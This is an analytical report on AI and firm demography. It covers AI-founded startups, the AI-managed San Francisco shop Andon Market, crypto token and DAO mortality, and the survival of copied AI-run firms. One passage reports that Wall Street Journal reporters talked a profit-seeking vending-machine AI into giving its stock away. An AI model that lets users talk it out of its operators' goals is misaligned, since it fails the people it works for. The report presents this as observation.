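AI may have raised founding rates by making firms cheaper to start or by giving founders something new to sell. Among the startups founded since 2023 that Bena and colleagues could classify, 42.8 percent offered products that depend on generative AI. These firms belong to a new and fast-growing population, and their numbers would have surged even if founding costs had stayed at their 2019 level. As that market gets crowded, its founding rate should fall. Savings on coding, marketing and customer service also raise founding rates in older industries,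 and that effect would last longer.

Other studies find effects of similar or smaller size. Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, found 6 percent more startups in the combinations of industry and state more exposed to generative AI. Part of the increase came through venture capital firms that invested in exposed markets, which made 7 percent more first investments, with an average size 12 percent smaller. In China, *AI as "Co-founder"* attributes 6.0 percent of national firm entry to AI by the end of 2024. All of that entry came from small firms, and fewer large firms entered.

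None of this evidence suggests that founding a firm is almost free yet. If AI raised φ by 20 percent in the invented example, the population would settle at about 173 firms instead of 154. The effect could grow, since most of these data end in 2024 or 2025 and AI agents have improved a great deal since.

### Smaller firms, and whether they last

New firms in industries exposed to AI have fewer employees than earlier ones did. Bena and colleagues found that initial employment at startups in exposed industries fell by nearly 25 percent relative to other startups, from an average of 4.6 employees. In *Leaner Startups, More Founders*, Bowen (2026) used data from the payroll company Gusto and found that firms founded in AI-enabled industries in 2024 had about 6 percent fewer staff after a year than those founded in 2023. PYMNTS reports an extreme case, the telehealth company Medvi, which Matthew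 Gallagher launched from home in 2024 with $20,000 and no employees. In its first full year, it had sales of $401 million and a net profit of about $65 million, a margin of 16.2 percent.

Most new AI companies depend on another company's model. Bena and colleagues rated only 5.2 percent of startups with AI-based products as having low dependence on outside AI services. A price rise or an outage at one large supplier could therefore hurt thousands of firms at once, even if they sell different things.

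There is little evidence on the survival of firms founded since generative AI. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) reports a study by Edoardo Marchesi and Sixun Tang, who found over 10 percent more firm formation in industries where AI suits the tasks of starting a firm. The new firms were also more likely to survive and grow. In Portugal, by contrast, cheaper registration brought in firms that closed sooner. The difference makes sense because AI can keep helping a founder with the accounts and customers, while a lower filing fee helps only once. The advantage may shrink once all competitors have the same help.

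In payroll data up to the first quarter of 2026, Esposito and Zhang found that industries more exposed to language models had neither more jobs at newly opened workplaces nor clearly larger job losses at existing ones. They note that a slow effect would look the same as no effect at this stage.

The number of businesses without employees rose by 1.56 million, or 5.1 percent, in 2024, compared with an average of 2.7 percent a year from 2012 to 2023. Esposito and Zhang don't attribute the jump to AI. It is also a net change, so it doesn't show how many businesses opened or closed.

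### A shop with an AI manager

Andon Market is a small shop in San Francisco that sells games, tote bags, books and household items. An AI agent called Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models, chooses the stock and sets the prices. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) lists the word game Bananagrams and several books about AI among Luna's picks. Luna also handles suppliers and hiring, while human staff greet customers and restock the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026).

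The shop belongs to Andon Labs, a company that studies how AI behaves when it runs things in the real world. Its founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, signed the lease and told Luna what they wanted, according to Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*.

Andon Labs and Anthropic first put an AI in charge of a vending machine at Anthropic's office, and later of another in the newsroom of The Wall Street Journal. The AI ordered stock, set prices and tried to make a profit. Reporters at the Journal soon talked it into giving everything away, and it went bankrupt. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs then moved on to shops and cafés, each with a lead agent and several helper agents for purchasing, messages and logistics. When a café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, interviewed applicants by phone and made the offers.

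Luna's memory is a weakness. In August 2026 the shop dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote and needed a reminder. According to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026), Luna gave repeated warnings and recommended the dismissal, and people reviewed the decision and carried it out.

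The business results are poor. In *On Running a Real Business*, posted on the shop's thirteenth day, Luna wrote that revenue was growing and mentioned consignment deals with local artists and a new book club, but warned that novelty would not sustain a three-year lease. By September, a reporter from the news site SFGate had found no customers and a shop "losing money fast," according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

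An ordinary boutique with Andon Market's losses would probably be planning to close. Andon Market can stay open as long as its owners think watching Luna is worth the losses, so its survival would be weak evidence that AI-run shops can cover their costs. A bad month is also weak evidence that they can't, since plenty of human-run boutiques fail too.

### Who asks for the company

The financial startup Meow and the AI "co-founder" Polsia already launch companies on request. Polsia's founder says about half of its customers leave within a month. If their businesses stop when they leave, many of these firms last less than a month.

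A person still starts the process. Polsia's customers ask for a business and pay for it, and Backlund and Petersson decided that there should be a shop. The AI agent Thomas comes closest to founding firms by itself, but its makers built it to do that, so it is in effect following a standing request. No AI in these cases decided, unasked, to start a company and then found the money for it.

A person is also needed to get an American tax number for a company. Since May 2019, applications for an Employer Identification Number have had to include the personal tax number of a responsible individual, and a company can't use its own number to get another. An AI-run firm setting up a second firm with its own tax number would need someone to act as that individual. As with identity checks, one willing person might do this for many firms.

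## Founding and death among crypto tokens and DAOs

Few populations come closer to free founding than crypto tokens, which people can create without a company, tax number or identity check. A token is a unit that people can own and trade on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together. In the first half of 2025 people launched about 30,000 tokens a day on one website, Pump.fun, and most of them were dead within about an hour. The data are also unusually complete, because a blockchain records every launch, including the kind of failure that modern union directories leave out.

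### How to launch a token or a DAO

A founder can create a token on Pump.fun, which runs on the Solana blockchain, by typing a name and uploading an image. This takes seconds and costs less than $20, according to *From Hype to Collapse* (2026). *Predicting the success of new crypto-tokens* (Marino, Naviglio and colleagues, 2026) reports that the site then creates a billion units of the token and offers about 793 million of them at a price that rises with every purchase. If the token's pot holds x SOL, Solana's own currency, and y tokens, the price is x/y. Each trade keeps x times y equal to a constant, k, so the price also equals x²/k.

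The pot starts with 30 imaginary SOL so that the first price isn't zero. Once buyers have added 85 real SOL, the pot's total, x, is 115, and the price is (115/30)², or about 15, times its starting level. The token then "graduates": the site moves the 85 SOL and the reserved tokens to an ordinary exchange. The token's total market value is then about $69,000.

A founder using the older route, through Ethereum or BNB Smart Chain, creates the token, opens a liquidity pool (a fund anyone can use to swap the token for an established currency) and puts money into it. *Token Spammers, Rug Pulls, and SniperBots* (Cernera, La Morgia and colleagues, 2022) puts the average fees for these steps and for withdrawing the money at roughly $9 on BNB Smart Chain and $380 on Ethereum, at mid-2022 prices.

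A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) is a group that holds funds and votes through software on a blockchain. Its founders publish this software, often by copying an existing program, and then sell or give away the tokens that carry voting rights. Fortune (2026) compares most DAOs to public companies, since members' votes count in proportion to the tokens they own. The fees are again small, but persuading people to join and keep voting is harder. Some statutes give DAOs a legal form, but a DAO can operate without one.

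Unlike a firm, a token has no staff or bills, makes nothing, and can't go bankrupt because it owes nobody anything. But tokens compete in the diffuse way that Carroll described for unions, since a trader who puts money and attention into one has less for the rest. People created 655,770 tokens on Pump.fun in September 2025. Marino and colleagues calculate that those tokens together had retained about $32 million of traders' money at the end of the month, which is about $49 per token.

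### Three offerings a day, then 30,000 tokens

The first boom came from initial coin offerings (ICOs), in which startups sold new tokens to the public to pay for products they mostly hadn't built yet. PwC's *6th ICO / STO Report* (2020) counts completed offerings that disclosed how much they raised. For Pump.fun, *Catching the Rug* (Li, Nott-Whaley and colleagues, 2026) and Marino and colleagues took their counts from the blockchain. *Auditing Collector-Generated Graduation Labels on Pump.fun* (Kamat, 2026) used a program that checked the site's fifty newest coins once a minute and could miss a few in busy moments.

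| Period | What was counted | Number | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Coin offerings | 49 | 0.1 |
| 2017 | Coin offerings | 552 | 1.5 |
| 2018 | Coin offerings | 1,132 | 3.1 |
| January to October 2019 | Coin offerings | 380 | 1.3 |
| 30 November 2024 to 30 June 2025 | Pump.fun tokens | 6,304,235 | 29,600 |
| September 2025 | Pump.fun tokens | 655,770 | 21,900 |
| 12 May to 10 June 2026 | Pump.fun tokens | 749,816 | 25,700 |

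By 2026 one website was adding almost as many tokens in an hour as the whole world had completed coin offerings in 2018. But an offering took much more work. The average one in 2017 stayed open for 29 days, and a serious one needed a team, a technical plan and a marketing campaign, none of which is needed to launch a joke coin.

### Four ways to call a token dead

In *Digital Tulips*, Benedetti and Kostovetsky (2018) studied 2,390 completed ICOs and counted a startup as dead if its Twitter account posted nothing in the fifth month after the sale (CryptoNewz, 2018). By that test, 44.2 percent were alive after 120 days. The test is rough because tweeting doesn't reliably show whether a team is still working.

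According to the paper's breakdown, as quoted by CoinGeek, 83 percent of the 694 startups that reported raising no money and never reached an exchange were inactive. So were 52 percent of the 420 that raised money but weren't listed, and 16 percent of the 440 that were listed. These groups add up to only 1,554 offerings, so the survival rate covers about two-thirds of the sample. It also mixes startups that never really began with ones that began and failed. Without the 694 in the first group, about a third were inactive.

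Buyers often did well anyway. Tokens that reached an exchange opened on average 179 percent above their sale price, after an average wait of 16 days. An investor who sold on the first day of trading had little reason to care whether the startup survived into the fifth month.

Cernera and colleagues used blockchain records to measure each token's life from its creation to the last event of any kind that its program recorded, such as a transfer. They traced 1,078,016 tokens on BNB Smart Chain and 323,863 on Ethereum up to March 2022. On each chain, nearly 60 percent lived for less than a day. About 16 percent of the BNB tokens and 32 percent of the Ethereum ones had no activity after their creation. This measure can overstate how long a token was in use, because one stray transfer a year later adds a year to its life.

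Li and colleagues used a stricter definition of death for Pump.fun. They counted a token as dead if its pool had lost 99 percent of its peak value, or if nobody had traded it for more than 80 percent of its life. Of 4.8 million tokens still alive five minutes after launch, 61 percent met the definition by the end of the first hour. This is a good estimate of deaths but a poor estimate of fraud. Li and colleagues call these deaths "rug pulls," the usual name for a fraud in which the creator empties the pool, but Marino and colleagues point out that Pump.fun's creators can't withdraw the pool and can only sell their own tokens. A token last traded in its tenth minute would also meet the definition by the end of the hour, even if its creator had done nothing wrong.

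Lee's *Dead Coins* gives a wider count, using data from GeckoTerminal, a site that tracks tokens on many blockchains. It counts a coin as dead if people no longer actively trade it, and dates the death by the last trade. It found that 245,049 coins died in 2023, 1.4 million in 2024 and 11.6 million in 2025. The count leaves out coins that never traded and Pump.fun tokens that never graduated, so it misses millions of failures. However, some coins that stopped trading in December 2025 may have traded again since, which would make the 2025 figure too high. Lee blames much of the 2025 toll on a crash that October. The final quarter had 7.7 million of the deaths, but that concentration may partly result from dating deaths by the last trade.

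### Few tokens reach an exchange

The share of new Pump.fun tokens that graduated to an exchange stayed below 2 percent every day in the last three months of 2024, according to *The Memecoin Phenomenon* (2025). In September 2025, about 0.7 percent graduated (4,338 tokens), half of them within 4.4 minutes. In Kamat's data for May and June 2026, the share was 0.21 percent.

The last number is probably too low. Kamat's program could record a graduation only while the token was among the fifty newest coins. With about 18 launches a minute, a token leaves that list in less than three minutes, and the typical graduate in 2025 took longer than that to graduate. Some tokens reappeared on the list later, but there is no way to tell how many graduations the program missed. Partly for this reason, Kamat has withdrawn an earlier claim that the graduation rate had fallen to about a third of its previous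 level.

Tokens that reach an exchange usually die quickly too. Li and colleagues applied the same definition of death to tokens on Raydium, the exchange that received Pump.fun's graduates at the time. About 82 percent of the tokens still alive after five minutes were dead within the hour.

### One account, 17,936 tokens

Cernera and colleagues found that 70 percent of the accounts that created tokens on Ethereum or BNB Smart Chain had made only one, while the busiest 1 percent had made about a fifth of all tokens on Ethereum and a quarter on BNB Smart Chain. One account made 17,936 tokens using only 76 names, and half of the tokens lasted less than 45 minutes.

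A typical token from that account was named after the subscription site OnlyFans. The creator opened a pool 12 seconds after making the token and put in about $7,180. About a dozen buyers added $958, and two hours later the creator withdrew everything. Cernera and colleagues looked for the same pattern, a single deposit followed by a single withdrawal of at least 99 percent, among tokens that had a pool and lived for less than a day. They found it in 266,340 of 414,936 such tokens on BNB Smart Chain (about 64 percent) and in about 81 percent on Ethereum.

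Only 39 percent of these operations on BNB Smart Chain made a profit, but one success could pay for many failures because the creator of a failed token got the deposit back and lost little more than the fees. An owner who starts fifty AI-run firms and closes the 45 worst would be relying on the same calculation, whether or not the owner was honest. Some of the buyers were sniper bots, programs that buy new tokens almost as soon as they go on sale, so a founder could attract customers before any person had noticed the product.

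Mass launching explains only part of the high death rate among tokens. On BNB Smart Chain, 65 percent of tokens from the busiest accounts lasted less than a day, but so did 57 percent of tokens from all other accounts.

On Pump.fun, 243,123 accounts created the tokens of September 2025, and a few made more than 2,000 each. The site pays creators 0.3 percent of the trading in their tokens before graduation, which gives them a legal reason to launch many. Practice and past success don't seem to help much. Marino and colleagues picked the 100 accounts with the best records among frequent creators in the first half of the month and followed their next 7,183 tokens. About 0.5 percent graduated, against 0.6 percent of tokens in general. This would fit the neutral model of cryptocurrency shares, in which chance alone decides which coins grow.

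### DAOs are abandoned more often than closed

Counts of DAOs vary by source. *Future of Algorithmic Organization* (Sharma and Wang, 2024) reports over 13,000, with $24.5 billion in funds. ForkLog gives more than 12,000 and roughly $28 billion for 2026. Praski, Fadeev and colleagues assembled a dataset of 31,002 DAOs, which had held votes on 220,960 proposals. That averages about seven proposals each, but large DAOs vote on hundreds, so many of the others must have voted at most twice.

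Where voting continues, few members take part. ForkLog reports average turnout of around 20 percent, while *New Online Communities* (2023) cites a study of five DAOs that found turnout of 1.77 percent. According to DL News, the number of proposals at six leading DAOs fell by 60 to 90 percent in a year, and median turnout fell at all of them except Lido. The number of votes cast still rose, so fewer people were using more voting power.

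Several studies find that power in DAOs is concentrated among a few participants. *Blockchain Governance* (2024) found this in all four large DAOs it studied, and *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* (2023) found it in all 21 of its DAOs, where the delegates who held most of the votes mainly represented a single token holder. Open trading in votes seems to increase this concentration. In *Unpacking How Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs) Work in Practice* (2023), DAOs whose voting tokens were for sale on the market became less decentralized over time, while those with one vote per person became more decentralized.

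One counterexample is *Democracy for DAOs* (Okutan, Schmid and Pignolet, 2025), which followed 14 DAOs on the Internet Computer blockchain through more than 3,000 proposals over 20 months and found that participation held steady or rose. Twenty months is a short time, and one of its three authors works for DFINITY, the foundation that develops the blockchain, but the result does suggest that voting rules matter and that apathy isn't inevitable.

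A DAO with no bills never has to close. CryptoNewz (2025) reported that Mango Markets, a cryptocurrency exchange run by a DAO, voted on more than 1,000 proposals and then went silent. The same article counts 273 DAO tokens and calls 63 of them, each worth less than $1 million, "effectively dead." Market value is a weak test of death, because a small group can keep running on very little money.

DAOs formally end mostly when somebody wants their assets or has a business to run. *ENS Proposal Signals Retreat from DAO Governance Model* lists several examples. SingularityDAO merged into another project in January 2025. In June 2025 Yuga Labs, a digital collectibles company, moved to dissolve the ApeCoin DAO and transfer about $168 million to a company-run entity. Tally, which sells software to DAOs, closed its own DAO in March 2026. Other DAOs have halted without a formal ending. Jupiter, a Solana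 exchange, has suspended votes since June 2025, and Scroll DAO stopped operating in January 2026 after its leader left. Counting only dissolutions as deaths would include ApeCoin but miss Mango Markets.

AI agents have voted in DAOs, but there is little good evidence on tokens that agents launched on their own. Shreves's blog post *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance* describes a platform where, at its peak, more than 200 agents handled $204 million in delegated votes. Several such experiments collapsed between September 2025 and March 2026, including x23.ai, whose tools had summarized proposals for 29 DAOs.

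### Crowding or lost trust?

The rise and fall of coin offerings resembles density dependence. Between 2016 and 2017 the number of offerings grew elevenfold, and the average sum raised went from $5.1 million to $12.8 million. Growing acceptance of coin offerings could explain this growth, but so could the boom in cryptocurrency prices.

Evidence of crowding is harder to find. The number of offerings doubled in 2018, but the average raise, excluding two giant sales, fell only slightly, to $12.3 million. Competition for limited money should have cut it more. PwC's count excludes offerings that raised nothing, which are the ones crowding would hurt most. Still, if crowding had caused the 2019 fall in offerings, the rapid deaths that Benedetti and Kostovetsky found should have made room for newcomers and the number of offerings should have recovered, but it had not by October.

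In *Ban, Boom, and Echo!*, Bellavitis, Cumming and Vanacker attribute the fall in coin offerings to a loss of legitimacy. China and South Korea banned the offerings in September 2017, and the researchers tracked offerings in up to 108 other countries until 2019. The number first jumped by 83 percent, as founders rushed to sell before their own governments acted, and then fell by 21 percent a quarter. The number of offerings that reviewers rated in the bottom tenth fell by 45 percent a quarter, while the number in the top tenth held up.

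This fits lost trust better than simple crowding, although crowding would also remove the weakest first. The bans took effect everywhere at once, so the study has no unaffected countries for comparison. Bellavitis and colleagues controlled for the Bitcoin price, news coverage and search interest, but anything else that went wrong in 2018 would look like an effect of the bans.

Fraud gave people reasons to lose trust in coin offerings. Lars Hornuf and colleagues examined 1,393 offerings in *Initial Coin Offerings, Information Disclosure, and Fraud*, and Bellavitis and colleagues report that about 20 percent of these were suspected or confirmed frauds. In *Don't trust, verify*, Phua, Sang and colleagues compared issuers' descriptions of 5,935 offerings across listing sites. Offerings with conflicting descriptions were more likely to be scams, and the conflicts don't look like honest mistakes.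 These frauds depend on a form that buyers already accept, so early growth in the number of offerings may attract people who later discredit that form.

People kept founding tokens after the frauds of 2017 and 2018 and the mass-produced scams on BNB Smart Chain, and launches eventually reached millions a year. But whom buyers had to trust changed. According to PwC, a growing share of offerings during 2019 took place on exchanges, which ran the sale for the startup. Pump.fun went further by giving every token the same code and starting price, so buyers don't need to check the code for traps or know who created the token. AI-run firms could similarly win acceptance through a marketplace or template supplier that customers already trust, but a scandal at one supplier could then discredit thousands of firms.

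DAOs fit the density model worst. Their estimated number hardly changed between 2024 and 2026, and DAOs in unrelated trades don't obviously crowd one another. Many founders have stopped believing in the form. One insider told Fortune's readers that "direct democracy is a bad idea," and Yuga Labs' co-founder called the ApeCoin DAO "sluggish, noisy and often unserious." This loss of belief is closer to Zucker's explanation for the decline of the Dutch fur industry than to crowding.

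The model better predicts how cheap founding affects density. In the invented example, foundings rose far more than the number of firms. Cernera and colleagues wrote in 2022 that sites such as CoinGecko listed about 13,000 cryptocurrencies, and by 2026 CoinGecko listed 17,325. Over the same years, launches rose from 1.4 million in the entire history of two blockchains to 6.3 million in seven months on one site. CoinGecko chooses what to list, so its total partly depends on its editorial judgment. But even among unlisted tokens, density must be far lower than the number of launches. If the average Pump.fun token traded for an hour, 25,700 launches a day would leave only about 1,100 alive at any moment.

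## Why young firms die, and whether copied firms would too

Ordinary businesses last far longer than Pump.fun tokens, but they too are most likely to close when they are young. Sociologists call this the liability of newness. In the United States, about one in five new workplaces closes within a year, and the closure rate falls as the survivors age. Most explanations concern the people in a new firm, who have to learn their jobs, come to trust their colleagues and find customers. A firm launched from a template could skip some of that learning, but it would still have to find customers.

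### Roles, strangers and customers

The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe coined the phrase "liability of newness" in his 1965 essay *Social Structure and Organizations*. He pointed out that people in a new organization have to learn roles that nobody there can teach them, whereas a clerk in an old firm can learn from the clerk who is leaving. Working out who does what takes time and causes quarrels, and the members are often strangers who have little reason yet to trust one another. Customers already buy from somebody else, and Singh and Lumsden count the failure to win them away among the key reasons new organizations fail.

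In 1984 Hannan and Freeman added that modern societies favor organizations that perform reliably and can account for what they did. Both require people to work the same way day after day, which gets easier as staff learn their jobs and outsiders get used to dealing with the organization. The habits that make an old organization dependable also make it hard to change, so in this theory organizations that resist change are more likely to survive.

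A copied AI-run firm would have a reproducible way of working from the start, almost by definition, because it was created by copying one. But outsiders would still have to get used to dealing with it.

### How fast the risk falls

John Freeman, Glenn Carroll and Michael Hannan tested the idea in *The Liability of Newness* (1983), using the life histories of American labor unions, semiconductor makers and newspapers. Death rates fell with age in all three populations, and the pattern held when they allowed for size. They described it with a formula adapted from the nineteenth-century actuary William Makeham:

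μ(t) = α + β · exp(−γt)

Here t is the firm's age and μ is its mortality rate. α is the rate that old firms settle at, β is the extra risk at birth, and γ measures how quickly that risk fades.

American official figures have the same general shape. Van Dyke (2025), in *Small Business Failure Rates in 2024*, gives survival of 79.6 percent after one year and 50.6 percent after five. The ten-year figure is in the title of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *34.7 percent of business establishments born in 2013 were still operating* (2024). For later ages there is an older group, which the bureau followed in *18 percent of businesses opening in March 1994 remained open* (2018). These survival rates imply the following yearly mortality:

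| Age | Average share closing per year |
|---|---|
| First year | 20.4% |
| Years 2 to 5 | 10.7% |
| Years 6 to 10 | 7.3% |
| Years 11 to 23 (the 1994 group) | 4.7% |

With α = 0.073, β = 0.21 and γ = 0.63, the formula matches the one-, five- and ten-year survival rates to within 0.2 percentage points. Three constants can usually match three numbers, so the later years are a better test. The formula predicts that only 13 percent of establishments would survive 23 years, but 18 percent of the 1994 group did, even though it had done slightly worse over its first ten years. The risk apparently keeps falling for decades instead of leveling off at α.

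These figures count establishments, usually single workplaces, from the quarter when they first had employees. A chain's new branch therefore counts as a birth, while a one-person business with no payroll doesn't appear. British figures are a closer match for AI-run firms because they cover businesses registered for value added tax or payroll tax, and fewer than a third of those born in 2024 had two or more employees. The Office for National Statistics found that 38.4 percent of British businesses born in 2019 survived to 2024. The comparable American figure is 51.6 percent, according to Axios (2025).

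The American firms may also have been lucky. Rim (2025), in *Half of new US companies disappear within 5 years*, notes that start-ups from 2018 and 2019 had the highest five-year survival rates on record, possibly because of pandemic loans, stimulus payments and the jump in online sales.

The age of establishments also affects an economy's average closure rate. According to *The Age of Oregon's Private Business Establishments* (Grimoldby, 2026), 11 percent of American establishments were less than a year old in March 2025. If 20 percent of those closed each year and 7 percent of the others did, the average would be about 8.4 percent. If cheap founding then tripled the share of new establishments to 33 percent, the average would rise to about 11.3 percent, even though the rates for new and older establishments hadn't changed. Someone who saw only the average might conclude that AI had made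 firms worse.

### Adolescence, smallness and obsolescence

*Firm Strategy and Age Dependence* (Henderson, 1999) describes two patterns, reported by ecologists, in which newborn firms are not the most fragile. Under a liability of adolescence, failure rates start low, rise to a peak and then fall. Under a liability of obsolescence, failure rates rise with age, typically because the firm doesn't adapt as the world changes.

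The liability of adolescence, in which failures peak some time after founding, comes from starting resources. A founder with savings can keep going without sales until the money runs out. An AI-run firm with $5,000, no customers and a compute bill of $500 a month can last ten months. If an owner launched 300 copies on the same day, each with that budget, all the ones without customers would close at the same time.

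Part of the disagreement is about when to start measuring a firm's age. Yang and Aldrich (2017), in *"The Liability of Newness" Revisited*, followed 1,030 American start-ups from the founder's first step toward a business, which often comes well before registration. Mortality was highest at the very beginning, at 0.031 a month (0.026 elsewhere in the paper), and fell to 0.015 by the fortieth month. At 0.031 a month, about 31 percent of start-ups die in a year. Both figures for the highest rate are well above the peak of 0.018 that Josef Brüderl and Rudolf Schüssler found among firms registered with Munich's chamber of commerce. Studies that start from a register miss the months when mortality is highest, because many ventures die before they are registered.

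Earlier registration could make AI-run firms look worse than they are. Today a founder may spend half a year planning a dog-grooming app, lose interest and never register a company. If an AI agent registers the company on the first afternoon, the same bad idea is recorded as a failed firm, which raises measured mortality.

Yang and Aldrich also found that what founders started with mattered less than what they did later. Ventures survived more often when founders put in more money, set up routines (by hiring an accountant, say) and got outside recognition, for example by joining a trade association. On average, founders invested about $33,000 in the first year and $62,000 afterwards. Some of the causation must run the other way, since people put more money into a business that is going well, although the researchers did allow for revenue and profit. In the study, hiring an accountant or joining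 an association also showed that a person was still trying. Those steps would show less about a copied firm, because an agent could take them within an hour and an owner with 300 firms is unlikely to try very hard at any one of them.

Smallness may explain some of the apparent effect of age. Small organizations tend to die more often than large ones, and nearly all new ones are small. Survivors also grow. Average employment among the survivors of the 1994 group rose from 9.1 in 1995 to 22.7 in 2017, so comparing old firms with young ones partly means comparing big firms with small ones. Freeman, Carroll and Hannan still found an age effect after allowing for size. But to the extent that size protects old firms, copying won't help, because a copy of a good small firm is also small and has only one or two customers.

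Obsolescence is more complicated for a copied firm because the firm and its design have different ages. A bookkeeping firm launched this morning may use a template written two years ago. *Paradise Lost*, a study of American communes from 1609 to 1965, separates these two ages. Individual communes gained from maturing and later suffered from old age, while designs gained legitimacy as they aged. The evidence that designs also went out of date was weaker. Unlike communes, though, copied firms depend on AI models that go out of date within months, so obsolescence will probably matter more for them, at least where owners don't update the template.

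### Strong and weak firms mixed together

A falling death rate doesn't prove that any firm gets better with age. Suppose half of 1,000 new firms are sturdy, with a 5 percent chance of closing each year, and half are fragile, with a 40 percent chance. Even if no firm ever improves or declines, the group's death rate falls over time because the fragile firms tend to close sooner.

| Age in years | Sturdy firms left | Fragile firms left | Average mortality |
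|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 22.5% |
| 1 | 475 | 300 | 18.5% |
| 2 | 451 | 180 | 15.0% |
| 5 | 387 | 39 | 8.2% |
| 10 | 299 | 3 | 5.3% |

Average mortality falls by almost two-thirds in five years because the fragile firms die off. A researcher who couldn't tell fragile firms from the others would see the pattern expected from a liability of newness.

Ecologists knew about this problem early. Singh and Lumsden report that mortality still fell with age in Hannan's 1988 models, which allowed for unmeasured differences between organizations. They add that in several studies the age pattern changed once researchers included other characteristics of the organizations. Learning and sorting probably both contribute, in proportions that vary between populations. Sorting among many grades of firm would also explain why mortality among American firms is still falling after twenty years, which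 is hard to attribute to staff learning their jobs.

The distinction matters for copied firms because firms from one template are nearly identical, so there is little to sort. If the template is fragile, its copies go on dying at 40 percent a year however old they get. But the owner can find this out quickly by launching 20 copies and abandoning the template if five or more die in the first year. This rule would catch about 95 percent of fragile templates and wrongly reject about one sturdy template in 400. A human founder with a single firm learns much less from its first year. These figures assume that copies die independently of one another, which is doubtful.

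### What a copied firm inherits

Stinchcombe's reasons don't all apply equally to a copy. Going through what an established firm has, item by item:

| What the original has | Does the copy get it? |
|---|---|
| Skills and routines | Yes, they are in the models, instructions and tools |
| Trust among the members | Mostly, if the members are the same agents. Human staff and suppliers start as strangers |
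| Records of past customers | Only if the owner may lawfully pass them on |
| Reputation and reviews | No, unless the copy trades under the same name |
| Bank account and licenses | No, a separate company needs its own |
| Contracts | No, they bind the company that signed them |
| Customers | No, the original is already serving them |
| Money | Only what the owner puts in |
| Debts | Generally no |

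A copied firm therefore inherits most of the internal advantages Stinchcombe attributed to established firms, but few of the external ones. Copying can also miss some of the internal advantages. Luna, Andon Market's AI manager, forgot its own attendance policy, so copying Luna's instructions would not have guaranteed that the policy was copied too.

The Makeham formula gives a rough estimate of how much inheritance could help. If a template removed half the extra risk at birth, first-year mortality would fall from about 20 percent to 14 percent, and five-year survival would rise from about 50 percent to 59 percent. If it removed all of that risk, first-year mortality would be 7 percent and five-year survival 69 percent. Nearly a third of the firms would still fail within five years, because established firms fail too. These gains assume an unchanged market. If every newcomer has a good template,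 the extra survivors crowd one another, and starting in a crowded market may raise firms' death rates long afterward, as in the density-delay research.

### Franchises, chains and spin-offs

Franchising copied businesses long before AI. A franchise outlet gets a tested routine, training and, unlike most AI copies, a name that customers already know. Yet when the economist Timothy Bates compared American small businesses that had opened in the mid-1980s, he found that about 35 percent of the franchise outlets had closed by 1991, against 28 percent of the independent businesses, even though the franchisees had started with more money. The routines may still have helped, since outlets often open in trades already full of other outlets and pay fees to the parent company. But the comparison shows that a good routine and a famous name can fail to make up for a crowded market.

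Arturs Kalnins and Kyle Mayer studied pizza restaurants in Texas in 2004 and found that outlets failed less often when their owners had experience nearby, but experience gained far away didn't help. Part of what keeps a restaurant open is apparently knowledge of its town, which doesn't help in other towns even when the chain sells the same pizza everywhere.

Sidney Winter and Gabriel Szulanski make the best case for copying in *Replication as Strategy* (2001). They counted more than 60 industries in which companies grow by opening many similar outlets, and argued that this is harder than it looks. A company first has to discover, by trial and error, which features of a successful outlet are worth repeating. Often nobody knows exactly why an outlet works, so it is safer to copy everything closely before changing anything. A copy of an AI-run firm's files includes useful features in them that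 nobody has noticed, but not features that were never in the files, such as a bus stop outside the door.

Firms also reproduce when senior staff leave to start their own. Damon Phillips studied Silicon Valley law firms from 1946 to 1996 in *A Genealogical Approach to Organizational Life Chances* (2002). New firms benefited from the resources and routines their founders brought with them, and the firms those founders had left became more likely to fail. Copying a template does the original no comparable harm, so an owner can do it 300 times. But a departing lawyer often takes clients along, and they may be the most valuable thing the new firm gets. A copied AI-run firm could get the same start only if its owner moved some of the original's customers to it, which would harm the original as the departures harmed the law firms.

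### Copying whole firms

In *What Fully Automated Firms Will Look Like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes copying that goes much further than franchising. He argues that training an AI to the level of a top engineer is expensive, but the owner can spread that cost over thousands of copies, each of which costs only its compute to run. An owner could also copy a small team that has worked well together and assign it to a thousand projects at once. Managers can be copied too, so one person's attention no longer limits the size of a firm.

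Patel quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who asked why excellent companies don't clone themselves until their descendants fill every market. Branwen answers that companies are made of people, who can't be copied, and that a company may not even reproduce itself over time, so it ages. Patel thinks an AI-run firm has neither problem. An owner could make a hundred copies of a gifted founder and give each one a different industry and its own starting capital.

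Patel is only 25 percent sure that this roughly describes how such firms will work, and he assumes AI that can do basically anything a person can. He deals well with the internal causes of early death but says much less about customers. He accepts that something would stay scarce, since a rival carmaker could clone Tesla's engineers but not its driving data. An owner can give such data to every copy for free, while a stranger who buys the same template gets none. Copies within one owner's family should then outlive copies launched by strangers, even if both start with identical instructions.

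Like Hadfield and Koh, he thinks AI would make companies much larger. But he doesn't expect one company to run the whole economy, because a firm's internal plans can drift from what customers want, and profits and losses correct that drift.

### Failing together

Copied firms share faults as well as skills. If a template miscalculates sales tax and no one notices, every bookkeeping firm launched from it will make the same mistake. A security hole in the template would also be in every copy, and all the copies would be affected if a supplier withdrew the model they run on.

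An average mortality rate doesn't show how likely copied firms are to close together. Suppose an owner has 300 copied firms, each with a 20 percent chance of closing in a given year. If the closures are independent, about 60 firms close in an average year, and the number is between roughly 46 and 74 in 19 years out of 20. Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance each year that a shared fault closes all 300 firms, and that in years without such a fault each firm has an independent 11 percent chance of closing. Average mortality is still about 20 percent, but about 33 firms close in a typical year and all 300 close in about one year in ten.

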